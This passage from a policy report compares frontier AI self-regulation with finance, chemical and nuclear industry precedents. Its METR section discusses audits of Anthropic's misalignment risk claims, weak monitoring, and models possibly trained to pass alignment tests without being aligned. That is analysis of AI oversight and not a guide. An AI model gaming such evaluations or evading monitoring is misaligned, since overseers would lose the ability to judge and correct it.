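A supervised AI regulator would face the nondelegation argument that Alpine Securities used against FINRA, which could have expelled the brokerage before any public official had considered the case. Suspending an AI company's main product could do the company comparable harm. But a model that is attacking other companies' computers may have to be shut down within hours, which leaves little time for a government agency to review the decision. The supervisor could avoid this problem by ordering suspensions itself, as Thomas broadly suggests, if it had enough skilled staff to act quickly.

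These doubts mostly don't apply to the planned authority because it would hold no government power, but it could run into antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. If three market leaders agreed to delay their next models by three months, they could appear to be restricting supply. Joint safety tests would be easier to defend. Thomas wants Congress to create an exception for coordination on safety. Until then, he argues, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement that protects the companies from antitrust claims. The government could also buy AI only from companies that meet approved standards, which would give companies a strong reason to follow otherwise voluntary standards.

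Supervision has also become less independent than it was when Congress designed the SEC. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* means the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas therefore hopes the industry body's board will provide independence, since only the board could dismiss its members. This would protect the board from a president who wanted to punish a particular company, but it would also make the board harder to correct if the companies came to dominate it.

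### What METR could and could not find out

METR is a non-profit that tests AI systems and reviews companies' safety claims. Its 2026 work at Anthropic is the best indication of what the accord's auditors might achieve.

Anthropic argued in its August risk report that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning an AI system acting on aims its developer did not intend, was low. It based this partly on the claims that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe unknown misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. The report included a review by Claude, Anthropic's model.

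An outside review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), followed on 20 October. The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. This difference matters because models become more capable every few months, so a conclusion that depends on their limits will stop being valid. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers also thought that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

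The reviewers could not establish whether the models were well aligned. They judged that Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could find weak steps in the argument but could not check whether the company had left out unfavorable evidence. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

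METR had much more access for its next assessment, of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It saw a private version of the risk report and extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so it is unclear whether the review influenced the decision.

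This time the public could check less of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list some of what it had to leave out. Anthropic's reason is serious, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could be dangerous. But the redactions also protect the company's commercial secrets, and readers can't tell how much each reason mattered. A government examiner could read the redacted material and check whether METR had described it fairly.

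### Who qualifies the auditors

Critics doubt that METR is independent enough to do this job. In September, Amodei promised to give embedded outside evaluators such as METR access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) responds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would often have to step aside.

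METR has publicly questioned Anthropic's safeguards and warning threshold, which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do. This weakens part of Gyges's criticism. The argument about authority is stronger, because METR can't make Anthropic answer a question or change a safeguard, and it can't review a company without its consent.

The planned authority would certify auditors, which could help if it set strict rules on conflicts of interest. But its founders are the companies that the auditors would examine. Candidates for its scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who founded METR and co-wrote the October review, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. Both know the subject as well as almost anyone, but the field is so small that most qualified people have worked with the companies, the evaluators or the government testers. Audit firms in finance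 had similar conflicts, and after the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002 Congress created a separate board, under the SEC, to inspect them.

Certification also assumes that auditors know how to measure what they are certifying. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to pass them. Financial auditors can check a company's balance with its bank, but AI auditors have no equally reliable record to check these scores against.

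Auditors could still do useful work for the companies now. They can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether staff can shut a model down, and whether the company reported every incident in its logs. They should be much more careful about certifying that a model is safe. If a company advertises a clean audit of its procedures as proof of safety, customers could end up worse informed than they would be with no audit.

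### What the new Congress might do

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Any bill not passed by then will lapse, so supporters of the FRONTIER Act will probably have to reintroduce it. The bill has sponsors from both parties and would put oversight of advanced AI under a civilian federal framework. One sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, told Nolan that this work belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

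Anthropic has drafted an alternative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers the leaked text stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. Because the draft would override so much state law, he isn't sure it would be better than passing nothing. For example, if Congress's first national AI regulation replaced California's SB 53 with a weaker duty, large developers in the state would have fewer obligations than they do today.

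Thomas argued in April that a bargain is possible, because industry wants one national rule instead of many state ones and safety advocates want enforceable rules. Either side can probably block a law that gives it nothing. Trump would also have to sign the bill, and he has shown little interest in going beyond voluntary promises. A federal law has become more likely, but the companies' own standards will probably be in use well before one takes effect.

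### The four answers

The companies wrote their own safety frameworks, and independent experts and legislators built on them in Europe and California. California's SB 53 requires the companies to publish and follow their frameworks and to report incidents, but lets them decide how much to promise. Europe gave officials more power to question the frameworks' content. The planned authority would let three of the companies write a common standard. Unlike SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, which have legal force, the planned authority and the White House Accord depend on voluntary cooperation.

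SB 53 probably raised minimum protection slightly, mainly by making it risky for a large developer to have no framework or to ignore the one it has. California would probably have had stronger protection if the governor had signed the 2024 bill. The planned authority doesn't yet have a record to judge. It wasn't the companies' first choice, unlike the derivatives dealers' promises of 1995, and they announced it after the federal plan stalled. The authority could still weaken a later law if officials accept its certificates in place of their own tests.

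The first useful evidence should come early in 2027, when the six companies' minimum standards are due. The accord doesn't require the companies to publish anything, but if they publish their standards, outsiders can compare them and see which company has promised the least.

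## When industry standards raise protection and when they hold it down

The four AI cases have almost no record of outcomes yet, so any explanation of when industry standards work has to come mainly from finance and other industries. The years in the table below run from the first industry text to a law or regulation on the same subject.

| Case | Author | Route to force | Regulator's change | Years to a binding rule | Sanction | Evidence on outcomes |
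|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment cards | Card networks | Contracts, then state law | Altered who pays after a breach | 3 (Minnesota), 5 (Nevada) | Fines, loss of card sales | Only 27.9% of assessed firms fully compliant at interim checks in 2019 |
| Derivatives | Dealers and their allies | Bank supervision and capital rules | Added a multiplier, later replaced much of the system | 3 (bank capital), 17 (dealers generally) | None in the dealers' own framework | Better controls, then huge losses in 2007 and 2008 |
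| Automated trading | Exchanges and trading firms | Regulation | Made brokers responsible; Europe tightened most controls | Under 1 (American shares), 7 (Europe) | Regulators' fines | Knight lost $460 million despite a binding rule |
| British scam refunds | Banks and consumer groups | Voluntary code, then statute | Covered every firm and split the cost | 5 | Ombudsman's orders, then the regulator's powers | Refunds rose from 54% to 65% of domestic losses |
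| Stockbrokers | Brokers' association | Statute | Took more control of the rules | 0 for members, 44 for nearly all brokers | Fines and expulsion | Many inspections, but inflated Nasdaq spreads |
| American banks' AI | Banks and their trade bodies | None so far | Neither adopted nor rejected it | None yet | None | None yet |
| Open-source AI controls | Banks and technology companies | None so far | FSB made a similar change on human approval | None yet | None | None yet |
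| Singapore's AI handbook | Financial and technology firms, with MAS | Supervisory guidelines | Made firms clearly accountable for suppliers' AI | None yet, 8 to final guidelines | A worse risk assessment by MAS | None yet |
| Frontier AI | Developers | State and EU law for some practices | Required safety frameworks | About 2 | Fines under those laws, none announced for the planned authority | Outside reviews, but no record of reduced harm |

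How quickly rules became binding explains little about how well they protected people. Brokers' rules bound members from the start but still failed investors on Nasdaq. British scam victims waited five years for a law, yet the evidence of improvement is strongest in their case. Nine cases are too few to prove a general theory, though they can provide counterexamples to one.

### A threat that lasts

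Trade associations don't usually volunteer to police their members. Jennifer Nash studied their environmental codes and found that the codes emerged in industries that the public and government distrusted or considered inherently unsafe. The finance cases mostly fit this pattern. Derivatives dealers wrote their framework while Congress was considering a bill, and British banks joined a drafting committee that their regulator had set up.

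The threat of regulation is more reliable at getting an industry to adopt a standard than at making that standard good. The dealers' promises helped weaken the threat that had prompted them. In Britain, however, the regulator soon proposed compulsory refunds, so the banks had little reason to think the matter was closed.

The position of frontier AI developers looks more like that of the derivatives dealers, because the White House hasn't said what will happen to a company whose standards turn out to be weak. Singapore's bank regulator has already published its own guidelines, so the banks' handbook can't easily replace them.

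### Sanctions and informed outsiders

Responsible Care, an American chemical industry programme, is a better test of what happens without sanctions. The industry's trade association launched it in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices but set their own targets, so a firm could technically have met the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Firms also assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled nobody for failing to meet the requirements.

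*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the programme's members with other chemical firms, using the pollution reports that factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. The sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. About 130 of the firms were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996.

They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. A plant that released ten pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of the alcohol would score 11. They then compared each plant's score with the score expected for its size and line of business, and combined the results for each firm.

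Members polluted more than comparable firms when the programme began, and they improved more slowly than non-members. A second analysis, which removed fixed differences between firms, found no statistically significant gap. It could detect an effect only from firms that joined or left after 1990, so it is weak evidence that membership did harm. But neither analysis found that membership helped.

The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but that total alone doesn't show that the programme worked. After 1990, members kept reducing emissions at their old pace while non-members sped up their reductions, possibly because the programme drew outside attention to the firms that hadn't joined.

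Members may have looked dirtier because they reported their pollution more carefully, and the study did not measure accidents, which the programme also aimed to prevent. Even so, a regulator in 2000 would have had little reason to rely on the programme.

Nuclear power is the standard example of self-regulation that worked. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. According to King and Lenox, a 1994 study by Joseph Rees credited the institute with great success in reducing the risk of accidents. They say the nuclear industry differed from the chemical industry in having fewer companies and government regulation that limited competition between them. The institute also had what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice shared its assessments of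 members with the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

The nuclear evidence is less rigorous than the chemical evidence. Every American nuclear operator belongs to the institute, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. But the institute could report a bad operator to someone with the power to close its plant, which the chemical association could not or would not do.

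King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders". Stockbrokers' regulators had sanctions and inspectors, but Nasdaq dealers had too much influence over these regulators for the inspectors to count as outsiders. Payment card assessors are outsiders, but they are not always informed, because they see a company's systems only periodically and many companies stop complying in between.

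The AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors, but an auditor who finds a dangerous weakness will need someone to report it to, and the White House Accord names no regulator with the power to act. American banks, by contrast, already have examiners who can inspect and punish them, but the banks' AI framework gives those examiners few measurable limits to check.

### Who pays when a safeguard fails

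A fishing community that overfishes loses its own livelihood. Chemical companies were protecting their shared reputation, a less direct interest. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect that reputation by changing public perceptions instead of reducing pollution.

Even firms that care about their reputation may not adopt safeguards. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often bears the cost when self-regulation fails. Suppose ten identical firms can each install a safeguard for $5 million, and each installation saves the industry $20 million in lost sales, or $2 million per firm. If all ten install it, each comes out $15 million ahead. But a firm that installs it alone spends $5 million to gain $2 million, while a firm that doesn't install it when the other nine do gains $18 million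 without spending anything. If the law made each firm without the safeguard pay the $20 million in losses it caused, every firm would install it.

Something similar happened in Britain, where the firms with the worst records of receiving scam money improved most once they became liable for half of each refund. They had known about the fraud for years and probably acted because it had started costing them money.

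The card networks' standard was strongest where the networks' own banks would otherwise lose money, as with stolen magnetic stripe data. It did less about internal encryption, which would have cost the banks money too. Nasdaq dealers profited directly from the harm to investors. Knight Capital is an exception, because it bore almost all the cost of its mistake and still had weak controls, since self-interest doesn't protect a firm from a danger it hasn't noticed.

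If this account is right, banks' AI standards should prevent harm to banks better than harm to customers, and so far they do. The open-source controls deal in detail with attackers who might steal a bank's files, whereas Singapore's lenders choose their own fairness tests and the thresholds for passing them. The gap could be much larger for frontier AI, because a company can lose no more than it owns, while an accident with a dangerous model could do the public far more damage than that.

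### Whether anyone can count the harm

King and Lenox could do their study only because American factories have to report their emissions. They warn that similar research would be almost impossible in many industries. Card security is one example, since the council that wrote the standard kept no statistics on breaches. By contrast, two academics were able to expose Nasdaq dealers' pricing because the quotes were public.

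Publishing numbers isn't enough by itself. Brokers' disciplinary records are public, yet most advisers who committed misconduct stayed in the industry. A precise number can also measure the wrong thing, as value at risk did.

Figures are most useful when they measure the harm itself, identify the firm responsible and reach someone who can act on them. Britain's refund figures met all three conditions. Banks could produce something similar for AI lending decisions without much new technology. This is harder for frontier developers because their worst risks are difficult to measure. They could at least publish incidents under a common definition, although a low count might only mean that nobody was looking for incidents.

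### Research on industry influence in AI

With few outcomes to study, researchers have looked mainly at how AI companies affect the rules. Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen identified agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, 13 advocacy, and ten influence over academic research. The experts mostly worried that companies would cause regulation to be absent, weak or focused on the wrong goals.

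Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the membership of the European committee that drafts technical standards to support the EU's AI Act. Its *Bias Baked In* (2025) reported that more than half the members came from companies or consultancies.

Interviews show what informed people believe, and seat counts show who could shape a text, but neither identifies a requirement that would have been stronger without the companies. The companies also employ many of the people who know how to test AI, so a committee with few of their staff might write worse standards. Comparing successive drafts with each participant's proposals would be more persuasive, especially if researchers could then check whether firms' safeguards changed.

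### Does a weak standard get stuck?

The argument that an early standard locks in weak protection has four premises:

1. Firms spend money to comply with the standard.
2. Auditors and software companies build their services around it.
3. Regulators refer to it in laws, guidance or examinations.
4. Revision then costs so much that the standard survives even when people know it is weak.

The first premise is clearly true of payment cards, though not all of a merchant's spending ties it to the card council's standard. Software patches, for example, are useful under any security rule, unlike reports in the council's format, which are useful only under its own standard.

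There is also good evidence that companies build businesses and systems around standards. Payment card security has its own approved assessors, and banks built systems around value at risk, a measure of potential losses. The same thing may be starting in AI, where KPMG sells help with a framework it contributed to.

Whether the third premise holds depends on how the regulator refers to the industry standard. Minnesota's copy of one card security rule has not changed since 2007, while Nevada's law follows each new version of the standard. American bank regulators have not endorsed the industry's AI framework, so they are free to ignore it.

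The fourth premise is the weakest. The card council has made large revisions to its standard, and Britain replaced its whole refund code. Underlying methods are harder to change, as bank regulators' long reliance on value at risk showed. For AI, this suggests that regulators should worry less about missing checklist items than about early decisions on method, such as rating a bank's overall use of AI instead of each system.

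Defenders of industry standards reply that a private body can fix a flaw faster than a legislature can. Responsible Care partly supports this. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the criticism by saying the association had replaced its old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. But Responsible Care was about 13 years old by then. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King claims some of the credit for the improvement, citing a federal report that gave his work with Lenox a direct role. If he is right, the association needed pressure from outsiders with data.

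AI developers can weaken their own safety policies as quickly as they can strengthen them, whereas a statute is slow to change in either direction.

### Vetting the standard-setter

A regulator can decide in advance which private bodies it will trust, to try to get the speed of industry standards without handing control to one group of companies. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) tried this in open banking, which lets customers send their bank records to another company, such as a budgeting app. Banks hold the data and the companies behind the apps want it, so each side could use technical standards to hurt the other.

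CFPB's *Required Rulemaking on Personal Financial Data Rights; Industry Standard-Setting* (2024) argued that detailed federal technical rules could quickly become obsolete. It therefore proposed letting companies use standards from approved private bodies as evidence of compliance. Its criteria resemble the White House circular's tests but also require transparency and do more to prevent one side from dominating. For instance, the CFPB can consider who owns a member, so a bank can't gain votes on the other side through an app it controls.

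In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) recognised its first standard-setting body, the Financial Data Exchange (FDX), which has more than 200 members. The CFPB's *Decision and Order* (2025) explains how FDX met each criterion for recognition.

| Criterion | What the CFPB wanted | What FDX offered |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | All interested parties can take part, including consumer groups | Any supportive organisation can join for a fee and propose changes |
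| Balance | No single interest dominates at any level | 12 board seats for data providers, 12 for companies that use the data, two for non-commercial members |
| Due process | Public procedures, notice and time to review drafts | Notice of meetings and access to other members' objections |
| Appeals | An impartial hearing | A written policy covering disputes about procedure |
| Consensus | General agreement, though not unanimity | Two-thirds of the board votes at a meeting |
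| Transparency | Public procedures | Published by-laws, and standards free to non-members |

The voting rule works well when everyone attends. Adopting a standard then takes 18 of 26 votes. Even with both non-commercial directors, the 12 data providers would be four votes short, so they would need support from the companies that use the data.

It works less well at a thinly attended meeting. The order's minimum quorum is a majority of the directors, or 14 on a full board, with at least three from each commercial side. If 11 data providers and three data users attended, a standard would need only ten votes, so the data providers could pass it by themselves. Notice requirements make that unlikely, but the CFPB could have ruled it out by requiring some votes from each side. Consumer groups have even less protection, because they share two seats with other non-commercial members and the 24 commercial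 directors can outvote them whenever the two industries agree.

Some of the other conditions deal directly with lock-in. Recognition expires after five years, so FDX must requalify. FDX's older standards didn't qualify automatically, and the reformed board had to vote on them again. The CFPB also required a policy to stop members from buying influence through extra payments. But it did not judge the quality of any FDX standard, so its criteria can show that a standard came from a fair process but not that it protects anyone.

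The arrangement has hardly had a chance to work. Banks sued over the main open banking rule on the day the CFPB finalised it in October 2024. A year later, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) barred the bureau from enforcing the rule until it had finished reconsidering it. The judge found reasonable the objection that the CFPB had set compliance deadlines before the private standards existed. He also accepted that banks could never recover money spent preparing for a rule the bureau was about to replace, so compliance costs, the first premise of the lock-in argument, became a legal reason to keep things as they were.

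The CFPB began reconsidering the rule in August 2025. Its notice contained no direct questions about standard-setting bodies, according to Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration*. A year later, the bureau sent a replacement proposal to the White House for review but had not yet published the text, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). Berry (2026) reported in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* that experts expected either banks or financial technology companies to sue, depending on how the proposal handled fees for data.

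FDX's recognition is set to last until 8 January 2030, and the injunction did not revoke it. The recognition order cites several legal powers, so it may also survive a new rule. For now, the recognition has little practical value because the CFPB can't enforce the duties that FDX's standards would help companies meet.

### How the AI bodies would score

None of the AI groups has applied for this kind of recognition, and open banking's criteria don't bind them, but the criteria are still a useful test.

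| Body | Openness | Balance | Due process, appeals and consensus | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Risk Institute and the banks' coordinating council | Partly: over 100 financial institutions took part | Fails: no consumer group among the named participants | Unclear | Partly: the text is free |
| FINOS | Passes: anyone can suggest changes | Fails: banks, technology companies and their contractors lead the work | Unclear | Passes: the text and its edit history are public |
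| Singapore's MindForge consortium | Partly: smaller firms have trade associations to represent them | Fails: no obvious representative for customers | Unclear | Partly: it published its handbooks |
| Planned frontier AI authority | Unclear: membership not settled | Fails so far: three large developers are planning it | No published rules | Fails so far |

All four fall short on balance. FINOS does best overall, but it offers funders a say in its priorities, the sort of arrangement that worried the CFPB. MindForge's lack of balance matters less than it would elsewhere, because MAS writes the guidelines that firms are held to.

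The frontier authority would be the hardest to fix. In open banking, two powerful industries want opposite things, so giving them equal votes lets each check the other. AI developers compete with one another, but they all save money if safety tests are cheaper. Adding Meta and a few smaller developers would make the authority more open, but the new members would share that interest in cheaper tests. The authority would need to give votes to groups with a reason to want stricter tests, such as business customers, insurers and independent safety researchers.

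The developers might accept this if they got something in return. FDX's board ordered major changes to its governance in April 2024, six months after the CFPB proposed its criteria, and FDX applied for recognition that September. California could offer a similar incentive. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how they use industry standards, and the state could count only standards from bodies that pass tests like these.
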